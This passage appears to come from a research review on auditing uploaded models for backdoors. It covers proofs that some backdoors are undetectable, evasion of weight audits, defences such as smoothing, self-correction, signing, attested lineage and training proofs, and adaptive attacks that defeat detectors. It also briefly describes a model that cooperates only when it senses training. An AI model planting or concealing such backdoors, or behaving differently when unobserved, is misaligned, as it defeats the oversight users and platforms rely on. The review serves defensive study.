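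Weight readers designed to ignore how weights are arranged are still at an early stage for language models. Wolanowsky and colleagues represent a transformer as a graph, with its weights on the connections, so that their reader can't distinguish between the versions they list as equivalent. Its error in locating the weights changed by fine-tuning was half that of earlier graph-based readers. They describe their tasks as small-scale stand-ins for real audits, and none involves backdoors.

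In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about another network's raw weights and used it to look for backdoors. Its training data included no backdoored networks, yet its AUROC was 0.93 on backdoors that leave a strong trace and 0.81 on a mixture of four types. The networks it examined had only about 2,000 parameters, and catching 94% of the strong-trace backdoors meant flagging 20% of harmless networks. Several of the questions ask about the size of particular matrices, which can differ between networks that compute the same function, and the paper does not report testing whether the model's answers stay the same across such networks.

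Passing such a test would show only that an adversary can't evade the audit by rearranging a model's weights without changing what it computes. The audit could still give the same wrong verdict on every equivalent version of a model. Hurtado's evading model came from further training, which changed both what the model computed and how its weights were arranged.

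## Which hidden behaviours can no detector find?

Each evasion described so far defeated a particular audit, and a better audit might have caught it. Cryptographers have proved that certain kinds of network can contain a backdoor that no audit would find, including audits nobody has invented yet. How much these proofs matter to a platform depends on their definition of "undetectable" and which networks they cover.

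### Two meanings of "undetectable"

Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights, so an honest trainer and one who adds a backdoor could each produce many different models from the same data. An auditor receives one model and has to judge which trainer made it. The audit's advantage is the share of backdoored models it flags minus the share of honestly trained models it flags. An audit that flags 30% of backdoored models and 10% of honestly trained ones has an advantage of 0.2.

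A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient audit can tell the backdoored model from an honest one much better than by guessing. An audit is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The two models may differ greatly, but finding the difference would take far too long. Proofs that a backdoor is undetectable in this sense assume that some mathematical problem is hard to solve, which nobody has proved.

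A backdoor is statistically undetectable if an honest trainer and one who plants the backdoor produce models with almost the same probability distribution. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the most by which any audit's flagging rate for backdoored models can exceed its rate for honest ones, even with unlimited computing time. If the distance is 0.05, an audit that flags 10% of honest models can flag at most 15% of backdoored ones.

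### Proofs for simple networks

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved the first theorems of this kind in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They consider classifiers, such as a credit-scoring model that a contractor trains for a bank. The backdoor lets anyone with a secret key reverse the model's decision on any loan application by changing the application slightly.

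One theorem applies to any training procedure, but it rules out detection only by black-box audits, which query the model without reading its weights. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nearly all cryptography depends on them. Under that assumption, someone can add a hidden behaviour to a model so that no efficient black-box audit can tell the altered model from the original. An auditor who reads the weights may well notice that the model contains something extra, but no efficient method will find an input on which the two models differ, so the auditor could not demonstrate what the extra part does.

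The other theorem covers white-box audits, but only of networks with one hidden layer of cosine neurons. The weights into that layer are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, no efficient audit can detect the backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data. This holds even if the trainer must use a prescribed algorithm on prescribed data and controls only the random numbers. A similar result covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that researchers should look for ways to neutralise backdoors without detecting them.

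Training a modern network adjusts all the weights in its many layers, which might erase anything hidden in the initial random numbers. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* (2023) called extending undetectable backdoors to such networks the big open question. An undetectable backdoor may also be of little use. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that in the cosine networks, an attacker without the key can efficiently do better than the key's owner.

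### Proofs for deeper networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to any training method, provided that honest developers also obfuscate their models before release. Obfuscation makes a program's workings unreadable without changing its behaviour. The proof uses a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which ensures that if two programs of the same size behave identically, no efficient test can tell which of them produced a given obfuscated version. With a further assumption about hiding messages in text, the result also covers language models. But the work is purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues call such constructions far from practical and object that even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits. The theorem does not apply to a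 platform that receives unobfuscated weights.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, describe a backdoor for pre-trained image classifiers and prove that no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish the backdoored model from a copy of the original with random noise added. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that such a copy would not occur naturally. The proof therefore leaves open whether an audit could distinguish the backdoored model from one trained normally.

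In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues proved statistical undetectability for a class of deep feedforward networks, in which data passes through the layers in one direction. The networks must meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a random matrix that reduces them to m numbers, and training never changes this matrix.
- The later layers roughly preserve distances, so a small change going in cannot become a very large change coming out, or the reverse.
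- The inputs are whole numbers in a fixed range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The backdoor lets the trainer take any input and produce a distant one that gets almost the same output from the network. Such pairs could cause false or missed matches in a sensitive system. The tax model's backdoor, by contrast, changes the answer.

If a network's first layer compresses n numbers to m, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Compressing 10,000 numbers to 100 gives √(m/n) = 0.1, and more compression makes it smaller. This bound needs no cryptographic assumption. The hardness of lattice problems is needed only to show that nobody without the backdoor can efficiently find such pairs. A fast algorithm for those problems would break the 2022 guarantee for cosine networks, but this backdoor would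 remain undetectable, although other people could then find similar pairs.

Honest networks of this class also contain such pairs, although nobody can find them efficiently. The dishonest trainer's network looks almost the same as an honest one. The main difference is what the trainer knows, which a closer reading of the weights cannot reveal.

The conditions exclude most networks in use. An image classifier with ten possible answers usually has to compress its data in a later layer, which the second condition forbids. An ordinary language model fails the first condition because training changes its first layer. Bogdanov and colleagues built a small demonstration network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers. Its first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so √(m/n) was 0.57, which guarantees little protection from detection. They leave the actual distance for such settings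 to future work.

### A game that gives the defender an input

Because these backdoors can defeat any efficient audit of the model alone, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender an easier task. The defender judges one particular input while the model is in use and need not search for the trigger. The game concerns functions that answer 0 or 1, and it goes as follows:

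1. The defender settles on a detection method, and the attacker learns exactly how it works.
2. The attacker chooses an original function f from an agreed class, and a distribution D that says how likely each input is.
3. A random draw from D picks the trigger x\*.
4. The attacker sees x\* and chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must disagree with f at x\*, but the chance that it disagrees on a random input from D must be at most ε.
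5. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f\* with x\*. The defender can read the function's full description and run it on more random inputs.
6. The defender accepts or rejects, and wins by accepting f or rejecting f\*.

If ε is one in a million, the backdoor can change the answer on at most one in a million random inputs. The defender's confidence is the chance of winning that a method guarantees against every attacker, which is 1/2 for guessing.

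### Why the trigger has to be random

An attacker who could choose everything would pick two functions that agree on almost all inputs, call either one the original, and use an input on which they disagree as the trigger. Nothing about the two functions would show which one was tampered with.

The order of the moves matters as well. Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs and each function in the class returns yes on exactly one of them. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x\*, they could make f return yes on x\* and f\* return yes on some other random input. Whether given f or f\*, the defender would see a function that returns yes on one random input, and an input on which it almost certainly returns no, so they could only guess which function they had.

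In the actual game, the attacker must commit to f before the trigger is chosen. The trigger is then almost certainly an input on which f outputs no, so f\* has to output yes on it. A defender who rejects whenever the output is yes will catch the backdoor, and will wrongly reject f only about once in a million games.

More generally, the trigger is a typical input for f, because it is drawn at random after the attacker has chosen f. Someone who can predict f's answers to most inputs can therefore probably predict its answer to the trigger, and f\* gives the opposite answer. Other restrictions on the attacker can also help a defender. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) describes a related game in which the attacker chooses specific inputs but has less control in other respects. That game also has a defence for every task of bounded VC dimension.

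### How rare the backdoor must be

The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, the class of rules "approve if income is above some threshold" has a VC dimension of 1. A threshold can be set to approve or refuse any single applicant, but with two applicants, no threshold approves the poorer and refuses the richer.

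Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing time, the best confidence a defender can achieve is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

Here Θ means "equal up to a constant factor", and the formula applies to classes with a large VC dimension. Detection works when ε is much smaller than 1/VC.

For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, if ε is one in a million, VC · ε is 0.001, and the method used in the proof wins at least about 98.5% of games. If ε is one in a hundred, VC · ε is 10, and no method can beat guessing, as the following attack shows. The attacker picks 1,000 inputs that the class can label in every possible way, makes them equally likely, and sets f's answers by tossing coins. Reversing the answer at x\* changes f on 0.1% of the inputs, which is within the 1% allowed. The answers are still random coin tosses after the reversal, so the defender cannot tell whether one was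 reversed.

A rarer backdoor is easier to catch in this game, although it is harder to find by trying inputs. If f\* can differ from f on only one input in a million, almost all its answers match f's, so the defender can use them to reconstruct f.

### Catching the backdoor by voting

In the proof, the defender does this by learning from examples. It runs the function on a sample of random inputs and uses the results to predict the answer for the suspicious input. It repeats this with fresh samples, takes the majority prediction, and rejects if that differs from the function's answer.

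Each sample must be large enough to train the learner but small enough that it probably contains no input on which the backdoor has changed the answer. If ε is one in a million, the defender can use 200,000 inputs per sample, and the chance that a sample contains a changed answer is at most 20%. Because the samples are independent, those with changed answers will almost never make up half the votes.

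For a class of VC dimension d, an older theorem by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth gives a learner that errs at most d/m of the time after m − 1 examples. Here that bound is about 0.5%. Voting does not remove these errors, because the learner may get the same input wrong every time. The proof allows for a wrong verdict in about 1% of games with the original function and 2% with the backdoored one, which gives the 98.5% success rate. If ε is one in a hundred, the same calculation allows only 20 examples per sample, far too few for a class of VC dimension 1,000.

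### When the defender has limited time

The learner in this proof can take exponential time, so the method is not practical as it stands. But many classes are efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable, which means that some algorithm, given a moderate number of random examples, quickly finds a rule that is very likely to be right on nearly all inputs. The defender can use that algorithm in the vote instead, so any such class can be defended efficiently as long as ε is small enough.

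A class of functions can be easy to defend against backdoors even if it is impossible to learn quickly. One example is a class of functions whose answers are all random, so that any two disagree on about half the inputs. No learner can predict an answer it has not seen, but the class is easy to defend because an attacker cannot find a second function that nearly matches the first, which a backdoor would require. Christiano and colleagues extend the example by letting each function have one exception, written into its description. This makes a backdoor possible, but the defender can detect it by reading the description and checking whether the input is the exception.

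The paper calls this example contrived and offers a more natural one in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input, and each branch ends in an answer. When all inputs are equally likely, a branch with 20 different questions receives about one input in a million. If a tree has 1,000 branches, at most 0.1% of random inputs can reach branches that long. A backdoor that affects extremely few inputs almost always needs a long branch, so the defender can follow the suspicious input through the tree once and reject it if its branch is too long.

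This defence examines how the function computes its answer, as a white-box audit does, so it can fail if the attacker rearranges the function. Christiano and colleagues give two logically equivalent formulas with the same backdoor. In the first, the trigger switches on a component that random inputs almost never switch on. In the second, no component ever receives an unusual combination of inputs, so a defender would first have to rewrite the formula, much as an auditor puts weights into canonical form.

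No such repair is available for general Boolean circuits, which are networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Under those assumptions, no efficient defender can do meaningfully better than guessing, even though the backdoor changes only one answer and the defender has the trigger. The attacker can choose a function whose answers look random to every efficient predictor, so the defender can't work out the right answer from the circuit's other answers. Obfuscation hides any signs in the circuit that it treats the trigger specially. With unlimited time, the defender would win almost every game, because VC · ε is close to zero.

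### What follows for trained language models

The case for pessimism is that an uploader can write any weights. Kalavasis and colleagues show how to convert Boolean circuits into neural networks, so a class of networks that includes the converted circuits is at least as hard to defend as the circuits. Eggen and colleagues report that other researchers have already built cryptographic functions into transformer language models. No efficient search can bring out the hidden behaviour in those models, although their construction is not fully undetectable. No efficient audit can therefore carry a guarantee that covers every set of weights someone could upload, so a guarantee needs some restriction on how the model was made.

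The favourable theorem is little help for large language models. Suppose a language model with eight billion parameters belongs to a class with a VC dimension of eight billion. For the voting method to guarantee 98.5%, ε would have to be about one in eight trillion, and each vote would need about 1.6 trillion examples. Networks often learn from far fewer examples than these worst-case bounds suggest, so the method might work with fewer, but without the guarantee. Real attackers also choose their own triggers. The defender in the game checks inputs during use, which a platform can't do once people have downloaded the model.

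No theorem here proves that hidden behaviour is undetectable in a language model trained in the usual way. The proofs need frozen random layers, added noise or obfuscation, and they usually assume that the defender has no trusted copy of the model from before the suspected tampering, though many platforms have one. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves think backdoors planted through poisoned training data would probably be detectable.

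*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a theorem that favours defenders. It covers attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels of training examples, which mark each input as a trigger or not. To install the backdoor, training has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot use this method to install a backdoor whose rule is too hard for that defender to learn.

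Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. The first rule depended on a single position in the list. After training on 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models told new triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85–93% accuracy. The second rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, and accuracy stayed at about 50% for both the backdoored and the defender's models. For three published backdoor attacks, the accuracies of the attacker's and defender's models differed by at most two percentage points.

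This theorem concerns reconstructing a trigger rule from labelled triggers, which an auditor with an unfamiliar upload usually doesn't have. In a further test, Kaneko obtained examples by searching the backdoored model for inputs that produced its secret response. This worked for triggers made of up to eight phrases that all had to appear, but mostly failed with ten. The search also required knowing the secret response in advance. The theorem does not cover an uploader who edits weights directly. It applies best to someone who can contaminate a company's training data but cannot alter the resulting model.

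A hidden behaviour might also arise without an attacker. Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in a model that learns to cooperate when it sees signs of being in training and to stop when those signs are missing. Nothing guarantees that such a trigger is random, and a defence that trains new models to vote might reproduce the same fault. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, but trained networks are hard to read anyway. However, the defender may have more information than the theorem about circuits assumes. In that proof, anyone with the secret key used to build the function could easily detect the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a record of the whole training process, including the data, might help similarly. A developer auditing its own model has that record, but a platform usually doesn't.

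## What protection is there without detection?

An undetected backdoor does no harm if it can't affect the answers people act on. Mitigation means using a suspect model in a way that stops any hidden behaviour from taking effect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and is harmless if there are none. People can also protect themselves by demanding evidence of where a model came from and how it was made.

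Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a tax authority that buys a model to screen returns for fraud. The model has the same kind of backdoor as the bank's loan model, so a small change to a fraudulent return, such as abbreviating the street address in a particular way, makes the model accept it.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

In randomised smoothing, the user adds random noise to each of many copies of an input, runs the model on every copy and uses the most common answer in place of the model's answer to the original input. The noise follows a normal distribution, and its standard deviation σ sets how far the copies stray from the original.

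Let p be the share of noisy copies that give the majority answer. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a set of notes from an MIT lecture, give a theorem that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. For any model with two possible answers, the smoothed answer is the same for every input within a distance

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original. Φ⁻¹(p) converts a share into a number of standard deviations: a normal variable has probability p of falling below that point. If σ is 0.5 and 90% of the copies agree, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. If 99% agree, R rises to 1.16, and if the copies are almost evenly split, it is close to zero. A trigger that changes the input by less than R can't change the smoothed answer.

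More noise increases R directly, but it also blurs the details the model needs, which lowers p and makes the answers less accurate. The user also has to run the model many times for each answer.

The theorem guarantees that the smoothed answer is stable, but that answer can still be wrong. Suppose the fraud model also has a secret list of people whose returns it always accepts. If someone on the list files a fraudulent return, the model wrongly accepts it and every similar one. The model then gives the same answer on nearly all the noisy copies, so p is close to 1 and smoothing gives the wrong answer with a large radius. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can corrupt a neighbourhood like this without noticeably reducing the model's overall accuracy, since one neighbourhood is a tiny part of all possible inputs.

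### Reconstructing an answer from random questions

Oblivious defence avoids this weakness by querying the model at random points across the whole range of inputs. The slides for the same lecture, *Backdoors in ML* (Vafa, 2026), use the example of a calculator with occasional bugs. To find 595 + 1431, the user picks a random number, such as 200, and enters 795 + 1231 instead. The total is the same, but a bug that affects only 595 + 1431 no longer matters. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result, a method called self-correction.

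It works because addition has a rule that connects the answer the user wants to the answers to random questions, and polynomials have such a rule too. Suppose the correct answers follow f(x, y) = x² + y modulo 11, the remainder when x² + y is divided by 11. There are 121 possible inputs. The user wants f(1, 4), which is 5, but the model has a backdoor at that input and answers 0.

The user picks a random direction, say (1, 1), and takes three steps from (1, 4), querying the model at (2, 5), (3, 6) and (4, 7). After t steps, the correct answer is

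g(t) = (1 + t)² + (4 + t) = t² + 3t + 5 modulo 11.

The model answers 9, 4 and 1 for t = 1, 2 and 3. Three values determine a polynomial of degree 2, and its value at zero is always

g(0) = 3g(1) − 3g(2) + g(3).

This gives 27 − 12 + 1 = 16, which leaves a remainder of 5. The user has recovered the right answer without querying t = 0, where the backdoor is.

An attacker can choose which inputs to corrupt but can't predict the direction. Each queried point, taken alone, is equally likely to be any of the 121 inputs. For a polynomial of degree d, the method needs d + 1 points, and the version that Alam and Saalmann describe tolerates a model that is wrong on up to 1/(3(d + 1)) of all inputs. With d = 2 that is one ninth, or 13 of the 121. The chance that any of the three answers is wrong is then at most one third, so the method gives the right result at least two thirds of the time. Repeating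 it with new directions and taking the most common result makes an error as unlikely as the user wants.

The user never examines the weights, so this defence works even against provably undetectable backdoors. It also fits real attackers better than the game devised by Christiano and colleagues, which required the trigger to be random. Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose the input, and assume instead that the attacker can't control what the correct answers are.

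### The structure that self-correction needs

Self-correction requires the model to be accurate on most inputs, which the user can check with a modest number of labelled examples. It also requires the correct answers to follow a known kind of pattern, which the user usually has to assume. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no self-correction method works for every possible pattern of data.

Cleaning methods exist for linear rules, polynomials and a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The method for the last class produces a complete cleaned model, which a platform could host. It uses the suspect model only to identify which combinations of inputs matter, then uses trusted data to estimate how much each one matters. The methods for linear rules and polynomials have to run each time someone wants an answer.

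The guarantees are weaker when inputs and answers are ordinary decimal numbers, because small errors grow as the user extends a line through several approximate answers. For a linear rule with n inputs, the basic method guarantees an answer within δ only if the model is usually within δ/(20n). With 100 inputs, getting an answer within one point requires a model that is usually within 0.0005 points. A refined method reduces the error growth from a factor of about n to about n^0.9 (roughly 63 instead of 100 for 100 inputs), but it needs trusted labelled examples and assumes that the noise in them is not malicious.

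For polynomials of degree d, the guarantee requires that the model be badly wrong on fewer than 1/(20d) of inputs, and the model's smaller errors can still grow by a factor of roughly (nd²)ᵈ, ignoring constants, where n is the number of input variables. With 100 variables and degree 2, that factor is 160,000. The proofs for linear rules and polynomials also assume that inputs cover a known region evenly, which loan applications don't. A bank could therefore rarely rely on these guarantees for a contractor's credit-scoring model, even if its lending rule were nearly linear.

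Self-correction depends on a task being "randomly self-reducible", and natural language may not be. Alam and Saalmann list this as an open question, and there is no known formula for working out the right answer to a tax question from the answers to random other questions. Rewording the question is closer to smoothing, because the new versions are all neighbours of the original. It might remove a trigger phrase, but a backdoor that responds to the subject of the question would affect every version. Many questions also have several good answers, so there may be no single correct one to recover. At present, oblivious defence offers no guarantee for a language model that answers in prose.

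### Signed releases

A publisher can sign a model file's hash with a private key, so that anyone can use the matching public key to check that the file is genuine. *Sentry* (2025) describes Sigstore, a software-signing system that also ties each signature to the signer's online identity and records it in a public log.

This takes very little computation even for a large model, since the computer only has to read each file once. The chip maker NVIDIA already signs the models in its catalogue. However, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking signatures when a server downloads a model is still a manual step, so many signatures may go unchecked.

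A valid signature shows that the holder of the key released exactly these files. A platform can use it to confirm that its reference model came from the stated publisher, which prevents an uploader from supplying an altered reference. But a publisher who has put a backdoor in a model can also sign it.

The signature also stops applying as soon as someone modifies the file. Many people run compressed copies that a third party made from the signed original. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face. None contained enough detail about how the publisher made the files for someone else to reproduce them exactly.

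Liu and Tsai could often reproduce the compressed files once they worked out what information was missing. On four repositories, the published information alone reproduced none of the files in the most common 4-bit format. With two further details, one about how the software handles decimal arithmetic and one about how it compresses each part of the model, seven of the eight files they tried came out identical on a standard processor. Publishers could therefore make many of these files reproducible by recording such details. A signature from the person who compressed the model would not rule out tampering, because a dishonest compressor can sign a tampered copy. Reproducing the file exactly does rule out tampering during compression, but if the original weights were malicious, an honest compression of them will match too.

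### Attested lineage

Attestation can also cover the steps that produced a model. Some processors and graphics chips provide a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the machine's operating system can't read or alter. When software starts there, the hardware signs a measurement of it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Someone elsewhere can then check which software the machine loaded.

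*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses this to record a language model's history. During fine-tuning, its software computes hashes of the starting model, the dataset, the settings and the finished model, and the hardware signs them together. The finished model's hash can serve as the starting model's hash in the next record. If one record shows that base model A and dataset D produced model B, and another shows that compressing B produced C, anyone who downloads C can trace it back to A and D.

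This adds less than 11% to the running time of common operations, in tests that included fine-tuning models with about four to eight billion parameters. That figure excludes the overhead of the trusted environment itself. The slowdown can be much larger when reading a large dataset from disk, because the software has to hash each record as it loads. For example, computing statistics on one collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) report training overhead under 8% for a similar system, but they tested it on only two fine-tuning pipelines. They work for Intel, which makes the hardware the system relies on.

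There is little evidence at larger scales. The largest model that Chantasantitam and colleagues trained from scratch had 124 million parameters. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes training today's large models inside a trusted environment as impractical. It proposes fine-tuning on ordinary chips, recording cryptographic commitments along the way, and recomputing a sample of the work on a trusted processor. A sample can miss a small change. If someone altered 10 of 1,000 segments and the verifier recomputed 100 at random, there would be about a 35% chance of missing every altered segment.

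Attested lineage also assumes that nobody has tampered with the hardware. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, as do Spoczynski and colleagues. That is a serious gap when an uploader trains a model on their own machine, because the person under suspicion has physical access to the hardware. An attestation from an independent cloud provider would be more convincing.

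Software can also be compromised after the hardware has measured it. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, warn that an attacker could exploit a bug in a machine-learning library to replace the weights while the program runs, and that the existing evidence would not reveal the change. They built a monitor that checks where the program writes its results. With the monitor, requests took on average 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for simple neural networks. These figures don't show how much it would slow a large language model.

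### Proofs of training

Cryptographic proofs can remove the need to trust a chip manufacturer. The trainer publishes commitments to the data and weights, which are short fingerprints that fix the contents without revealing them. The trainer then translates each training step into a long list of equations and produces a proof that the committed numbers satisfy them all. Checking the proof is quick and doesn't require seeing the data or weights.

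In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) created such proofs for LoRA fine-tuning of models with up to 13 billion parameters. The proofs cover the model's calculations on the training examples, the gradient calculations and the resulting change to the adapter. A valid proof shows that the trainer carried out the stated step correctly, rather than editing the weights by hand and passing off the result as ordinary training.

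Proving time is the main obstacle. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one of these steps takes two to four minutes on a data-centre graphics chip, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a 1,000-step run that normally takes a few minutes would take roughly 34 to 69 hours. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports a faster 17 to 31 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues could find no stated model size on which to base a comparison.

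Proving a large model's entire training from scratch is not yet feasible. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead prove how a finished model performs on a test, which takes much less computation. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the questions, then proves the model's score. The developer therefore can't train the model on the questions or substitute another model after seeing them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the researchers estimate from timings of separate operations that the main calculations take 131 seconds to prove. Committing to the weights takes longer but is needed only once. The resulting score is trustworthy for the chosen questions, but the researchers warn against reading it as a guarantee of safety or provenance. A backdoored model can still get a perfect score if none of the questions contains its trigger.

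Even a complete proof of training leaves several ways to add a backdoor. The undetectable backdoor in cosine networks requires control of only the random numbers used in training, so someone other than the trainer has to supply them. A proof that covers only fine-tuning doesn't rule out a backdoor already in the base model. Alam and Saalmann stress that cryptography can't force a trainer to use honest data. If someone adds examples to the tax model's training set that pair an odd phrase with a fraudulent scheme, correct training will teach the model the backdoor, and the proof will still be valid.

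An auditor who can read the dataset may find those examples, and the commitment shows that the trainer used that dataset. But people mostly want these proofs when the data must stay private, so outsiders cannot inspect it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a partial remedy called ZkAudit, in which the developer proves the result of any calculation that an auditor later requests. The auditor could use it to count examples containing a suspicious phrase, but would have to know which phrase to look for.

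### Comparing the trust required

Each protection removes the need to trust some people or equipment, but still depends on others. The table also includes repeating the training, which Xia and colleagues discuss as an alternative to proofs. Several parties run the same computation and a referee resolves any disagreement, so the result is sound if at least one party is honest.

| Protection | What the user must still trust | What the user no longer has to trust |
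|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | The model's answers to most inputs near the one in question | Its answer to that exact input |
| Self-correction | That correct answers follow a known pattern | The model's maker, weights and training |
| Signed hashes | The publisher and the security of its key | The website that delivered the file |
| Attested lineage | The chip makers, the attested software, the machine's physical security, the data and the base model | The trainer's account of which data and settings they used |
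| Proof of training | The cryptography, the data, the base model and the source of random numbers | The trainer's honesty about the procedure and the hardware it ran on |
| Repeated training | At least one party that repeats it, the data and the base model | The original trainer's account of the procedure |

For a small adapter with public training data, repeating the training is probably the most practical choice. It takes about as much compute as the original run, whereas a proof takes around a thousand times more. The platform could then host its own retrained copy, which would exclude any changes the uploader made outside the stated procedure. The platform would still need to check the data for poisoned examples and get the base model from a publisher it trusts.

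## What should an adversarial test of an auditing defence include?

A platform that can't repeat an uploader's training or verify an upload's history has to rely on an audit. It needs to know how often the audit would catch someone trying to pass it, but few studies have measured that. Researchers who protect image classifiers faced the same problem almost a decade ago, and their early tests were badly misleading.

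### What happened with image classifiers

Changing an image's pixels by amounts too small to notice can make a classifier mistake a cat for a truck. The changed image is called an adversarial example, and many researchers have built detectors for them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors and evaded all of them. Six were much weaker than their designers believed, even against a strong attack that wasn't designed to evade them. Another caught 98.5% of altered images of handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it, but an attacker who did know succeeded every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger.

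A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all said to withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier. Attacks tailored to the defences broke six completely and one partly. These seven had relied mainly on making the classifier's gradients useless, which stopped standard attacks from finding adversarial examples that still existed. The designers of one defence had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues found a practical one that reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

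Designers then began to test their own defences with tailored attacks, about a third of them in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen recent defences they chose, using already well-known tools. Designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that this kind of test cannot be automated.

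The same thing has since happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) studied twelve defences against prompts designed to make a model misbehave. Most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero. When the attacks were adapted to each defence and given plenty of computing power, the success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences. These studies concern images and prompts, so they don't give a failure rate for model audits, but they show that a designer's own test can greatly overstate a defence's strength, even when the designer has tried to think like an attacker.

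### Why model audits are harder to test

In most adversarial tests of image models, the attacker may change each pixel by only a small fixed amount, such as 8 steps on a scale of 255. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that language-model research has no comparable limit, especially when the attacker can change the model itself. An uploader can alter any weight by any amount. The only constraints are that the hidden behaviour must still work and the model must still be useful, and both are hard to measure.

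An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong. Success is harder to judge with a language model because someone has to decide whether free-form text is harmful, and researchers often use another language model to do this. Rando and colleagues describe several problems with this. Some AI judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. An attack can fool the judge as well as the defence. A defence that uses the same judge internally will automatically get a perfect score.

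Trials of an audit also take more work. A tester can alter thousands of images in an afternoon, but each audit trial needs a complete altered model, and the adversary may have to train many versions to produce it. Tests of audits therefore tend to be small. Hurtado's adaptive test, for example, used one model.

The closest existing work is on model-tampering evaluations, which measure whether a safeguard survives changes to a model's weights or activations. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge from an eight-billion-parameter model. It tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks, five that changed only the input and six that changed the model. The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of this knowledge, on which guessing gives 25%.

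| | Score on the hazardous-knowledge test, across the eight methods |
|---|---|
| After removal | 24–32% |
| After the strongest input attack | 27–39% |
| After the strongest attack on the model itself | 57–71% for seven methods, 36% for the other |

The method that held the score at 36% also badly damaged the model, which got 0.12 on a conversation test, compared with 0.78 for the original. Anyone who looked only at the attack results would have chosen this model as the best defended.

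Casper and colleagues report that tampering evaluations still have no standard procedure. They knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They also found that designers often report that a safeguard withstands thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, while the best resistance that outside testers have confirmed is several hundred training steps. A step can use several examples, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is still a good reason to have outsiders test an audit.

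### Stating a claim that a test could disprove

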